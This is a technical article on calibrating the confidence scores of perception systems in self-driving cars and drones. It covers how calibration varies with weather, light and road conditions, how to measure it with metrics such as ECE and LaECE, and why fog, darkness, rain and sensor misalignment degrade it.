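# Calibrating perception systems for weather, light and road conditions, and monitoring their calibration while they run

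## What it means for a perception system to be calibrated

A perception system is the part of a self-driving car or robot that turns camera images, laser scans and radar returns into a description of the surroundings. Its models are mostly neural networks, and they attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each thing they report. The rest of the software treats this score as the probability that the report is correct. Calibration is the agreement between these scores and the share of reports that are correct. A model can be well calibrated on a clear day but badly overconfident at night or in rain, and its output may not show the difference, because a score of 0.8 looks the same in both conditions.

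### Outputs, and what happens to the scores

The most familiar perception model, the object detector, outputs a list of boxes for each image or laser scan. Each box has a class label, such as "car" or "person", and a score. A segmentation model gives every pixel a label, such as "road", "pavement" or "vehicle", and a score. Other models estimate quantities with error bars, such as a distance of 40 metres to the car ahead, with a 90% interval from 38 to 42 metres.

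A drone runs much the same software. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) describes a quadrotor whose detector processes about 30 camera frames a second and feeds a tracker at a similar rate, while a planner computes a new path about ten times a second. Each path therefore depends on bounding boxes from roughly three frames. No person checks these boxes first, so the downstream modules act on the detector's scores whether or not those scores are reliable.

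The next stage is usually a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames into one moving object and uses their scores to decide which boxes to consider. Most trackers keep only boxes above a threshold such as 0.5, according to *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's example, a person's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as something blocks the view, and the track disappears although the person is still there. The paper's own tracker splits the boxes at 0.6 by default. It matches the high-scoring boxes to existing tracks, then tries the low-scoring ones on the tracks left over. Only a high-scoring box can start a new track, so a pedestrian whose scores stayed around 0.5 would never get one, however often the detector found her. *ByteTraX* (2026), which revises that tracker's thresholds, still describes the discarding of correct low-scoring detections as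 a bottleneck.

Sensor fusion, the combining of reports from several sensors, uses the scores as numbers to calculate with. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, derive a rule for a colour camera and a thermal camera from Bayes' theorem. For each class, multiply the two probabilities, divide by how common the class is, and rescale the results so that they sum to one. The rule is optimal if the two sensors' measurements are independent of each other once the true class is fixed. If "person" and "no person" are equally common, scores of 0.80 and 0.70 combine to

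0.80 × 0.70 / (0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.90.

The fusion rule raises the confidence when two sensors agree, as it should. But if only 53% of the colour camera's detections with a score of 0.80 are correct at night, the rule should use 0.53 instead of 0.80, which lowers the combined confidence to 0.72. The rule cannot detect this error from the scores. A similar problem affects position, because the rule averages the two boxes and weights each by one over its stated variance. A sensor that understates its variance therefore gets too much weight, and its errors shift the combined box more than they should.

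However, better calibration does not guarantee better fusion. *Representation Before Weighting* (2026) studies how to combine pretrained models that label 3D scans. Recalibration cut one model's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 29.20% to 1.54%, but weighting the models by their calibrated confidence scored 34.51 on the paper's main measure, slightly below the 34.87 for plain averaging. The paper's sensible explanation is that fusion also depends on which classes each model can recognise and on whether the models make the same mistakes.

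Planning comes after detection and forecasting, so errors in either can affect the planner. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, lists misplaced boxes, wrong classes and swapped identities among the errors that carry through to forecasts of where other road users will go. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) built a planner that treats another vehicle's future position as a bell-shaped distribution. The planner draws an ellipse that should contain that position with a chosen probability, enlarges it to account for the size of both vehicles, and keeps its own car outside it. If the predicted spread is too small, the ellipse is too small as well, and the probability that it contains the other vehicle's position is lower than the one chosen.

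It is less certain how much calibrated inputs to a planner matter for driving. When Shah and colleagues cut one predictor's variances to a quarter in simulation, the car's progress rose from 0.60 to 0.70 of an expert driver's and the time to collision fell from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the standard errors are around 0.1 for progress and 0.7 to 0.8 seconds for time to collision, and doubling the variances did not lengthen the time to collision. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) reports that a planner among pedestrians succeeded more often when the predictor's calibration error was close to zero, but that modest improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference. The case for calibrated inputs currently rests more on how planners calculate than on measured safety gains.

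### The definition

Checking a score requires knowing whether the prediction was correct. This fact, called the outcome, becomes known later and depends on a correctness rule. For boxes, the usual rule requires the right class and enough overlap with the true box. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, have an IoU of 0.5. A stricter rule turns some correct detections into errors, so a detector that is calibrated at an IoU threshold of 0.5 can be overconfident at 0.7 with the same boxes and scores.

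With the rule fixed, let S be the score of a prediction. The model is calibrated if, for every value s that the score can take,

P(correct | S = s) = s.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 detections it scores at 0.8 should be real. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident at that score; if 95 are, it is underconfident. In *Can We Trust You?*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) found that one car detector for laser scans was overconfident at scores below 0.7 and underconfident above. They apply the same idea to error bars. If a detector gives 100 positions, each with a 90% interval, about 90 of the true positions should fall inside their intervals.

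### What calibration leaves out

Calibration and accuracy are different properties, and one can improve while the other gets worse. When Feng and colleagues trained a detector, the error in one of the box coordinates kept falling, but the calibration error for that coordinate tended to rise after the 65th pass through the data. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images only and tested them in fog, rain and snow and at night. One of the five, YOLO11m, lost 54% of its average precision, a standard accuracy measure that counts both wrong boxes and missed objects, at night. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of similar scores, was lower at night (0.014) than in clear weather (0.021).

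The figures for people help to explain how both can be true. About 75% of the detector's "person" boxes were right by day and 74% at night, but the share of people it found fell from 55% to 36%. Calibration measures computed on a detector's boxes leave out the pedestrians it misses, because a pedestrian without a box has no score. Other detectors in the same test got worse in both accuracy and calibration. The ECE of DETR, which has a different design, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. The study is a preprint, and its clear and bad-weather images came from different datasets, so weather was not the only thing that changed. It is still a useful warning against inferring calibration from accuracy, in either direction.

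Calibration is also separate from ranking. A model ranks well if its correct predictions tend to score above its wrong ones. Halving all of a calibrated model's scores preserves their order but makes them miscalibrated. Conversely, a detector that gives every box a score of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell correct boxes from wrong ones. Some uses of the scores require only the order, while others require the probability itself, as *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents* (2026) points out for a system that feeds class probabilities into an estimate of risk.

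Scores need to be calibrated if they are used to decide which boxes to keep. Suppose a designer will accept λ false alarms to avoid one missed object, and a box has probability p of being real. Keeping the box has an expected loss of 1 − p, and dropping it has an expected loss of λp, so keeping it is better once p exceeds 1/(1 + λ). Taylor (2026) applies this rule to a camera detector in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. With λ = 4 the cut-off is 0.2. If only 15% of boxes that score 0.25 in fog are real, the rule keeps boxes that the designer's trade-off would drop.

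A tracker with a fixed threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) applied temperature scaling, a correction with a single fitted number, to the scores of a drone detector and left the tracker's threshold at 0.3. Tracking accuracy fell from 64.28 to 62.16. The detector was already well calibrated and the correction made its ECE slightly worse, so this is not an argument against calibration. It does mean that anyone who changes the scores has to recheck every threshold that uses them.

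Calibration is also different from the ability to recognise unfamiliar input. A separate check can flag an image as unlike the training images, but the detector's scores for that image may still be reliable. Mahin and colleagues tested YOLO detectors that had trained on no night scenes, and the detectors' ECE stayed below 0.03 in every condition. A detector can also be miscalibrated on familiar input, as Feng and colleagues' laser detector was on held-out scans from the dataset it had trained on.

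A confidence score also does not measure how dangerous a mistake would be. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) reports that the lowest detection confidence in a planning cycle explained 9.1% of the variation in risk, while the distance to the nearest obstacle explained 36.8%. Safety margins based on confidence alone would have given the smallest buffer to the closest and most critical class of object.

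Sensor calibration is different from calibrating a detector's confidence scores. It means measuring where a sensor sits, which way it points and how its optics bend light, so that software can translate a pixel into a direction in the world. Gammelli and colleagues cover it in a chapter on camera models. A drone can have perfectly measured cameras and still have an overconfident detector. The two kinds of calibration are related when faulty geometry or optics cause errors that the confidence scores do not reflect. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (Wolf, Braun and Ulrich, 2024) gives windscreens as an example. Each windscreen distorts light in its own way, enough to blur the image from a telephoto camera, and a network trained on sharper images can become overconfident when it receives the blurred ones.

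### Calibration within a condition

The definition above averages over everything the system encounters, so it can hide a lot of variation. Suppose a car's detector produces 1,000 detections, each with a score of 0.8.

| | Detections | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 747 | 83% |
| Night | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Together | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

At a score of 0.8, the detector passes the test exactly when day and night detections are pooled. But it is underconfident by 3 percentage points by day and overconfident by 27 at night, so when a planner receives a score of 0.8 on a dark road, the detection has only a 53% chance of being correct. The errors cancel in the pooled result because there are nine daytime detections for every one at night (9 × 3 = 27).

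The pooled share also depends on the mix of day and night detections. If half of the detections fall at night in winter, the pooled share drops to 68%, even though the model and its behaviour by day and by night haven't changed. For the same detector on a drone that inspects power lines only after dark, the share is 53% from the first flight.

So the definition needs a second variable. A condition is a stated combination of weather, light and road or site, such as rain at night on a motorway. Write C for the condition. A model is calibrated within condition c if, for every score s,

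P(correct | S = s, C = c) = s.

If a system is calibrated in every condition, it is calibrated over any mixture of them, since a mixture of groups that are each 80% correct is itself 80% correct. But a system can be calibrated over a mixture without being calibrated in each condition, as the table shows. It is therefore natural to require calibration within each condition of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to operate.

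There is good reason to doubt that detectors are calibrated within each condition without further work. *MotionSync* (2026), a paper on 3D tracking, states that detector confidence is not calibrated across weather or range. Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, observe that the distribution of scores can change significantly with the sensing conditions. They also note that splitting a dataset into conditions leaves few samples in each, and that someone has to decide in advance which splits matter. However fine the split, calibration within a condition is still an average, for instance over near and far objects or wet and dry patches of road, so it cannot guarantee anything about a single detection.

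### From a definition to a running system

A model that is calibrated at release can become miscalibrated later. Engineers fit a model on one set of data and run it on another, and any difference between the two, such as a new city, a worn lens or the first snow, is a distribution shift. Some shifts, but not all, make the model miscalibrated. This is the reason to add a runtime monitor, a component that runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when the model's predictions become less reliable than they were.

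*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes a monitor for robot failures that compares the current episode with a set of normal episodes and raises an alarm when the deviation passes a threshold computed from that set. It needs no examples of failure, but it does not test whether the robot's confidence scores are right. A calibration monitor has to compare predictions with outcomes. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, proposes such a monitor and notes that watching the error rate alone can miss a model that becomes more overconfident while its accuracy stays the same. His monitor detects change, so it raises no alarm for a model that was miscalibrated from the start and stays that way. It also needs to know the outcomes, and no one labels the pedestrians a car encounters as it drives.

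Engineers therefore start work on such a system before release. They measure its calibration in each condition, find out why it changes, and correct the scores and the thresholds that depend on them. Once the system is in service, they collect outcomes, or the best available substitutes, and watch for changes in calibration. They also need to decide what the car or drone does after an alarm, and to test the monitor before anyone relies on it.

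## Measuring calibration condition by condition

An engineer measures calibration by running the model on labelled recordings and comparing its scores with how often it was right. The procedure has six steps: choose the conditions, collect labelled drives in each, fix the correctness rule and the lowest score that counts, group the detections by score, compare confidence with accuracy in each group, and work out how uncertain the comparison is. Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because the choice of cut-off can change the result tenfold, and in the sixth, because labelled data from bad weather is scarce.

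### Conditions and labelled drives

The conditions come from the operational design domain, and every extra distinction multiplies their number. Four kinds of weather, two of light and three of road make 24 conditions. It seems best to start with the few distinctions that engineers expect to matter most, and to choose them before anyone looks at the results. If someone tests 24 conditions at the usual 95% level, about one will look miscalibrated by chance.

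The drives must be separate from those used to train the model or correct its scores. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) fits its corrections on a random 70% of a validation set, tests them on the remaining images, and repeats the split 20 times. Driving footage should be split by whole drives, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The labels may also be less reliable in the worst conditions. If a person labelling a dark image misses a pedestrian that the detector finds, the detector's correct box counts as an error.

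Simulated weather allows a cleaner comparison because the scenes stay the same. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) tests detectors on 250 street images and on the same images with simulated fog that limits visibility to 600, 300 or 150 metres. Any change in calibration therefore comes from the fog. But simulated fog may differ from real fog, and the 750 foggy images show only 250 different scenes.

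### Choosing the correctness rule

Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, give a definition of calibration that leaves the correctness rule open. Let Z be the degree to which a box is correct, between 0 and 1, computed from its overlap with the true box. The detector is calibrated if, for every score s,

E[Z | S = s] = s,

where E stands for the average. If Z is 1 when the IoU reaches 0.5 and 0 otherwise, this is the definition from the previous section. If Z is the IoU itself, a score of 0.7 means that such boxes overlap their objects by 0.7 on average, with false boxes counted as zero. The second reading carries more detail about position. However, it is no longer a probability that the box is correct, so a fusion rule or planner that expects a probability shouldn't use it as one.

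Researchers average accuracy over several IoU thresholds, but Kuzucu and colleagues show why this fails for calibration error. For example, a box with an IoU of 0.60 and a score of s is correct at a threshold of 0.50, where its error is 1 − s, and wrong at 0.75, where its error is s. The average of the two errors is 0.5 whatever the score, so it doesn't distinguish good scores from bad ones. Results at two thresholds are useful if the evaluator reports them separately.

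A fixed overlap threshold is also much harsher on small objects. For two boxes of the same width w and height h, shifted by dx and dy pixels,

IoU = (w − dx)(h − dy) / [2wh − (w − dx)(h − dy)].

Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, apply this to people in infrared images from drones flying at 60 to 130 metres. A box that is off by two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically has an IoU of 0.87 on a person 32 pixels wide and 96 high, 0.65 on the median person in their dataset (12 by 19 pixels), and 0.30 on the smallest (about 4 by 12 pixels). With a threshold of 0.5, only the last box counts as an error, although all three are off by the same number of pixels. A detector will therefore seem to become more overconfident as the drone climbs, even if its boxes stay as accurate in pixels.

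Their alternative rule treats each box as a bell-shaped distribution and converts the distance between two distributions into a score between 0 and 1. For boxes of equal size, the score is exp(−d/15.6), where d is the distance between their centres in pixels and 15.6 is the typical box size in the dataset. Among detections with an IoU below 0.5 and no other person they could have matched, 83.8% score above 0.5 under this rule. That figure needs caution because the rule is lenient. It accepts equal-sized boxes with centres up to 10.8 pixels apart, which is nearly the width of the median person, and for a person 4 pixels wide the boxes need not even touch. The median offset of these detections was 4.5 pixels, so many were probably good enough to act on. For a drone that guides a search team, a limit in metres on the ground might work better than either rule.

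### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

After fixing the rule, the evaluator sorts the detections into bins by score, for instance ten bins of width 0.1, and computes the average score and the share correct in each bin. The evaluator then draws a reliability diagram for each condition, plotting the share correct against the average score. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration, and points below it mean overconfidence.

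Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin b holds n_b of the N detections, with share correct acc_b and average score conf_b, then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|.

For a detector, the share correct is the precision, the number of correct boxes divided by the number of boxes. Researchers call this version detection ECE, or D-ECE. They can also group the boxes by position and size before comparing scores with precision. This generally shows worse calibration at the edges of the image than in the middle, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). But grouping the boxes this way takes a lot of data. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* uses five bins each for score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height, which makes 3,125 cells to fill.

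The number of bins affects the result, because overconfident and underconfident detections in the same bin cancel out. Kuzucu and colleagues used a related measure and found that one detector's error rose from 12.7% with 25 bins towards 27.1% as they shrank the bins to one detection each. The larger figure includes the ordinary scatter of single detections around a well calibrated average, so neither figure is the true error. Popordanoska and colleagues do without bins. For each detection, they average the correctness of all the others, giving more weight to those with similar scores, and compare the average with the detection's own score. This method still requires a choice of how close scores must be to count as similar. When comparing conditions, making the same choice for all of them matters most.

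ECE usually covers only the score of the top class. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022) found detectors that looked well calibrated on that score while the probabilities of the other classes were off. A fusion rule that multiplies class probabilities uses all of them, so if a detector gives 0.6 to "pedestrian" and 0.4 to "e-scooter rider", both numbers need checking.

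### The low-score pitfall

Suppose a detector outputs 900 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which 1% are correct, and 100 boxes with a score of 0.8, of which 50% are correct. Anyone who acts on the second group is relying on scores that are 30 points too high. Yet

ECE = 0.9 × |0.01 − 0.01| + 0.1 × |0.50 − 0.80| = 0.03.

If the evaluator drops the boxes that score 0.01, the same detector's ECE is 0.30. Detectors produce many such low-scoring boxes, and most systems discard them before any other component uses them.

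The effect is worse when comparing conditions. Suppose rain makes this detector output 1,900 faint boxes instead of 900 and changes nothing else. The ECE falls from 0.03 to 0.015, so the detector appears better calibrated in the rain. This could partly explain why the YOLO detectors of Mahin and colleagues had such a low ECE at night. Mahin and colleagues don't report the lowest score at which they counted a box, so it is hard to tell. Taylor, who used a detector from the same family, kept boxes with scores down to 0.001.

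One partial remedy is average calibration error (ACE), which gives every occupied bin the same weight. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) reports ACE for this reason and describes ECE as less informative for safety work. The table gives ECE and ACE for the example, along with the Brier score, which is the average of (s − y)² over all detections, where y is 1 for a correct box and 0 for a wrong one.

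| | All 1,000 boxes | Only the 100 boxes at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| ACE | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.34 |

Low-confidence detections dilute all three measures, though they affect ACE least. However, ACE gives a bin with five detections as much weight as one with five thousand, which is a problem in rare conditions, where many bins are nearly empty.

The Brier score is still worth reporting because, unlike ECE, it reflects how well the scores separate correct boxes from wrong ones. The detector from the previous section that scores every box at 0.8 has an ECE of zero, and so does one that gives 1 to every correct box and 0 to every wrong one, but their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0. For the 100 boxes in the table, the Brier score of 0.34 splits into 0.09 from miscalibration (0.30 squared) and 0.25 that would remain if the detector scored them all at 0.5. The second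 part grows when a scene is harder to read, so a higher Brier score at night does not by itself mean worse calibration.

### Thresholds and mismatched sets of boxes

The obvious fix is to count only boxes that score above a cut-off, but this requires choosing the cut-off. Kuzucu and colleagues criticise a common practice in which researchers compute D-ECE on boxes that score above 0.30, but average precision on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, however low those scores are. The two results then describe different sets of boxes, so a vehicle that runs with a single cut-off would get at most one of them.

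The cut-off can also change how detectors rank. Of five detectors in the paper, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a cut-off of 0.30 and the best at 0.70. *Cal-DETR* (2023), a method that trains a detector to be calibrated, did better than simple temperature scaling at 0.30 but worse at every other cut-off. Using the same cut-off for every detector distorts comparisons of accuracy too. At 0.50, RS R-CNN was ahead of one detector by about 10 points of average precision and of another by about 20, mostly because its scores are higher. With cut-offs chosen for each detector, it was slightly worse than the first and slightly better than the second.

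Average precision can't help to choose the cut-off, since it is highest when the detector keeps every box. Kuzucu and colleagues instead choose it on validation data by minimising an error that penalises false boxes, missed objects and loose boxes together:

LRP = [FP + FN + Σ (1 − IoU)] / (FP + FN + TP).

FP, FN and TP are the numbers of false boxes, missed objects and correct boxes, and the sum runs over the correct boxes. Calibration and accuracy are then both measured on the boxes that pass the cut-off. This is sensible for comparing detectors. For a system about to go on the road, the natural cut-off is the one the vehicle will use, and it should stay the same in every condition. If a tracker also uses boxes below the cut-off, as some do, those boxes need a separate measurement.

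Duplicate removal raises the same issue. Many detectors propose several boxes for each object, and a later step deletes all but the highest-scoring one. Huseljic and colleagues treat this filtering as the first of three stages in an evaluation, followed by matching boxes to objects and choosing a measure, and point out that it can bias the result. The figure to report by condition is the one measured after filtering, because it tests what the vehicle receives. Measuring before filtering tests the network, which may help to find the cause of a problem.

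### Including the position of the box

D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the overlap rule the same as a perfect one. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, object to calibration measures that ignore the quality of the box, and proposed the localisation-aware ECE (LaECE). It compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes, class by class:

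LaECE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_b (n_kb / N_k) · |conf_kb − prec_kb × IoU_kb|,

where K is the number of classes and N_k the number of boxes of class k. If boxes that score 0.8 are right 80% of the time with an average IoU of 0.75, their contribution to D-ECE is zero, but LaECE expects a score of 0.6 and records an error of 0.2.

Kuzucu and colleagues drop the overlap threshold. In their version, LaECE₀, the ideal score of every box is its IoU. A box with an IoU of 0.48 should then score 0.48, whereas under LaECE with a threshold of 0.5 its ideal score would be zero, the same as for a box that overlaps no object.

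No detector is likely to do well on all of these measures at once. In the same paper, a correction fitted to lower D-ECE reduced it from 12.8% to 0.9% on a large set of everyday photographs but raised LaECE from 13.2% to 16.3%. The choice of measure should depend on how the downstream software uses the detections. D-ECE suits a fusion rule that needs the probability that a detected object is real, and LaECE suits a module that selects the most accurately placed boxes.

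Averaging over classes keeps cars from outweighing pedestrians in the score. But when a detector outputs no boxes of some class, the formula divides by zero, so Kuzucu and colleagues leave that class out. A detector that stops finding buses at night can therefore improve its LaECE if buses were its worst-calibrated class.

### Distances and box edges

A model that reports a distance or the position of a box edge with error bars needs a different test. Take the earlier example of a car at 40 metres with a 90% interval from 38 to 42, and suppose that the predicted distribution is bell-shaped. The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability that the model gave to values no larger than the true one. If F is the predicted cumulative distribution and y the true value, then

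u = F(y).

A true distance of 41.5 metres gives u = 0.89, and 43 metres gives 0.99. If the model is calibrated, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a histogram of u over many predictions is flat. If the error bars are too narrow, too many true values fall far out on either side, and the histogram is highest at both ends. If they are too wide, it is highest in the middle. A slope means that the model's estimates are consistently too near or too far. Plotting a separate histogram for each quantity in each condition shows which of these faults occurs in rain or at night. The share of true values inside the 90% interval would show only that something is wrong.

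The evaluator should report the average width of the error bars alongside the histogram, because error bars can be well calibrated, and so give a flat histogram, but still be far too wide to steer by. For this test, the evaluator should also match boxes to objects with a loose overlap rule. Only a matched box has true edges to compare with, and a strict rule excludes the boxes whose edges are furthest off, which makes the errors look smaller than they are.

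### Missed objects and empty space

None of these measures counts missed objects, and a detector can miss many. Taylor cites a result from Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector trained on one driving dataset and tested on another missed 58.1% of the objects, though only 13.2% of its boxes were wrong. A calibration error for that detector covers fewer than half of the objects. The simplest safeguard is to report the share of missed objects next to every ECE, for each condition and at the same cut-off.

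A planner also needs the probability that the stretch of road ahead is empty, which an ordinary detector doesn't output. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) explains that the labels mark objects, the network learns everything else as background, and nothing in the training objective measures how likely an unmarked area is to be free. Multiplying the "no object" probabilities of all the small cells in the area would be valid only if the cells erred independently, but one dark patch can make every cell around a pedestrian miss her.

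Their own model predicts a density instead: the expected number of object centres per unit of image area. Adding up the density over a region A gives the expected number of centres in it, Λ(A). The model assumes that the number of centres follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of finding none is

P(A is empty) = exp(−Λ(A)).

If the expected number of objects in the region is 0.05, the predicted probability that it is empty is 0.95. A lorry can cover part of a region while its centre lies outside, so a second version of the calculation also uses the predicted box sizes. The evaluator can test these probabilities by checking whether about 95% of the regions given a probability of 0.95 were empty. The paper reports good calibration on street, indoor and drone images, which makes the approach promising, but it is new and the paper does not claim that it is more accurate than established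 detectors.

### How many detections are enough

If n independent detections have a true share correct of p, the 95% margin of error on the measured share is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). To fix a share near 0.8 to within 5 percentage points,

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246.

This number is for one score bin in one condition. Ten bins of similar difficulty in each of 24 conditions would need about 59,000 independent detections, which is a strong reason to use fewer bins and fewer conditions.

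Frames from one drive are not independent. A camera that follows the same van for ten seconds at 30 frames a second records 300 detections, but if the detector gets the van right in one frame it will probably get it right in the next. Suppose each drive contributes m detections, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two detections from the same drive. The required number grows by a factor of

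1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 detections per drive and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the 246 detections needed rise to about 1,180, from about 60 drives. Longer drives help little, because even with unlimited footage from each one, the same precision would take about 49 drives (246 × 0.2). The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and engineers have to estimate it from their own recordings. They can get margins of error that account for this correlation by resampling whole drives at random, with repeats, recomputing the ECE each time, and reporting the range that holds 95% of the results.

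Small samples also raise the ECE, because it adds up absolute gaps, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. A perfectly calibrated detector with 25 independent detections in a bin at 0.8 will show a gap of about 6 percentage points on average. With 2,500 detections, the gap is about 0.6 points. An ECE from a few night drives will therefore tend to exceed one from hundreds of day drives even if calibration is the same in both. To make the comparison fair, the evaluator can draw many day samples of the same size as the night sample and see how often their ECE is at least as high as the night ECE.

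Public test sets for bad weather are small by this standard. Taylor lists one with 101 real images of fog and another with 1,027 images spread over fog, rain, snow and sand. Mahin and colleagues used 487 night images, which contain 57 buses and 22 trucks. Even if a detector found all these vehicles, scored each near 0.8, and each appeared in a separate scene, the margin of error would be about 10 points for buses and 17 for trucks. Three of the five detectors found just 5 of the 22 trucks. One of them, YOLO11m, had a precision of 12.6% on trucks, which implies about 40 truck boxes. With 5 correct out of 40, the true precision could plausibly be between 5% and 26%, even before the boxes are split by score. These results show that YOLO11m is poor at finding trucks in the dark, but 40 boxes are far too few to tell whether its truck scores are calibrated.

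## Why weather, light and roads change calibration

Two detectors can have the same ECE at night for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. A dirty lens needs cleaning, a camera knocked out of position needs a new sensor calibration, and a noisy image may need a correction to the confidence scores. A new road can worsen the calibration of those scores even when the images are perfect, because the objects on it are rarer or more common than in the training data.

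### Fog, darkness and glare

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere towards it. The usual model for the brightness I of a pixel is

I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd),

where J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, A the brightness of the fog itself, d the distance and β the density of the fog. The quantity t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

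Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a pedestrian in a dark coat (0.2) stands in front of a pale wall (0.6). Both are about equally far away, so the fog adds the same amount to each, and their difference shrinks from 0.4 to 0.4t. With β = 0.02 per metre, the difference is 0.15 at 50 metres, 0.05 at 100 metres and 0.02 at 150 metres, or about five of a camera's 256 brightness levels. Kuzucu and colleagues used this β for the densest of the three simulated fogs in which they tested detectors. In the same fog, a car 10 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast, so a single calibration figure for "fog" averages over distances at which the images differ greatly.

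A lidar measures distance with laser pulses, which pass through the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back. If the fog weakens the laser as much as it weakens visible light, only 14% of the return from 50 metres reaches the sensor. Droplets close to the sensor also reflect some of the pulse, so the scan misses real points and includes false ones. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) simulated these returns using droplet sizes instead of visibility alone. In strong fog, detection accuracy for cars fell by about 10%.

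Camera images are noisier in the dark because each pixel collects fewer photons. A pixel that collects N photons has a random error of about √N, so the error is 1% of the signal with 10,000 photons by day and 10% with 100 at night. Amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves.

Glare destroys information in the image. When an oncoming headlight raises a pixel to its maximum value, the camera records any brighter light as the same white. A pedestrian whose outline lies inside that white patch does not appear in the image, and no later processing can recover the outline.

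### Rain, snow and dirt

Rain streaks cover small parts of an image for a frame or two, so their direct effect is often modest. Wet surfaces can do more harm. A wet road mirrors tail lights, and the reflections have the same colour, spacing and movement as the real lights. It also reflects laser pulses forwards, away from the sensor, so lidar records fewer points from the road. Spray behind a lorry can produce a dense cluster of points where there is no solid object. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists weaker returns, clutter from droplets and sparser points as the main ways bad weather corrupts lidar data.

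Unlike weather in the air, dirt and water drops on a lens stay in one place. A smear hides the same patch of every frame, so the same errors repeat. A tracker that counts ten similar frames as ten independent confirmations will then be overconfident.

### Windscreens and disturbed sensor calibration

Wolf and colleagues explain that windscreen blur is a particular problem for telephoto cameras because the lens magnifies the distant road and spreads the distortion over several pixels. In an ordinary car camera, the same blur is narrower than one pixel and does no visible harm. Each production car's windscreen also differs slightly from those of the test cars that recorded the training images.

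Wolf and colleagues also added simulated blur to street images recorded without a windscreen, then trained a segmentation network on them. The network was most accurate on images with the average blur of its training set, and less accurate with perfect optics. Replacing a worn windscreen or fitting a better lens is therefore also a distribution shift, and it makes sense to measure calibration again afterwards.

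Disturbing a sensor's calibration can misalign the data in systems that combine sensors. If a knock turns a camera by half a degree, an object 50 metres away appears 44 centimetres to the side of its position in the lidar data, which is most of a pedestrian's width. The fusion software then pairs lidar points from a pedestrian with pixels from the wall behind her. Both sensors may still be working perfectly, and their individual scores may not change.

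Temperature and age can put a sensor out of calibration, just as a knock can. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of sensor faults, draws on research on how stable a lidar's geometry is across temperatures and over its lifetime, and on studies of misaligned radar. *Online Target-less Radar-LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration via Joint Optimization* (2026) points out that recalibrating sensors in pairs can also introduce errors, because the camera–lidar, lidar–radar and camera–radar results may not agree. Its method calibrates all three sensors together while the car drives, and reduced the rotation error between radar and camera by about 65% compared with an existing camera–lidar method.

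Fusion software can also tolerate small errors. *RAF* (2026), a detector that combines camera, lidar and radar, compares each cell of the lidar scan with a small window of pixels around its expected position and keeps the best match. This prevents a slight misalignment from looking like sensor disagreement. However, the best match in a window is never worse than the match at its centre, so a larger window also raises the apparent agreement for cells with no true match. The calibration of the fused scores therefore needs rechecking whenever the window changes.

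### Slow changes over months

Some changes are too gradual to notice from one day to the next. Johansen, Nasrollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Who Cares about the Weather?*, used footage recorded over nine months by a fixed thermal camera, with more than 900,000 labelled images. A thermal camera records heat, so a person who stands out against a cold wall in January may almost vanish against a sun-warmed one in July. Earlier work on the same footage found a statistically significant link between a detector's loss of accuracy and changes in temperature and humidity.

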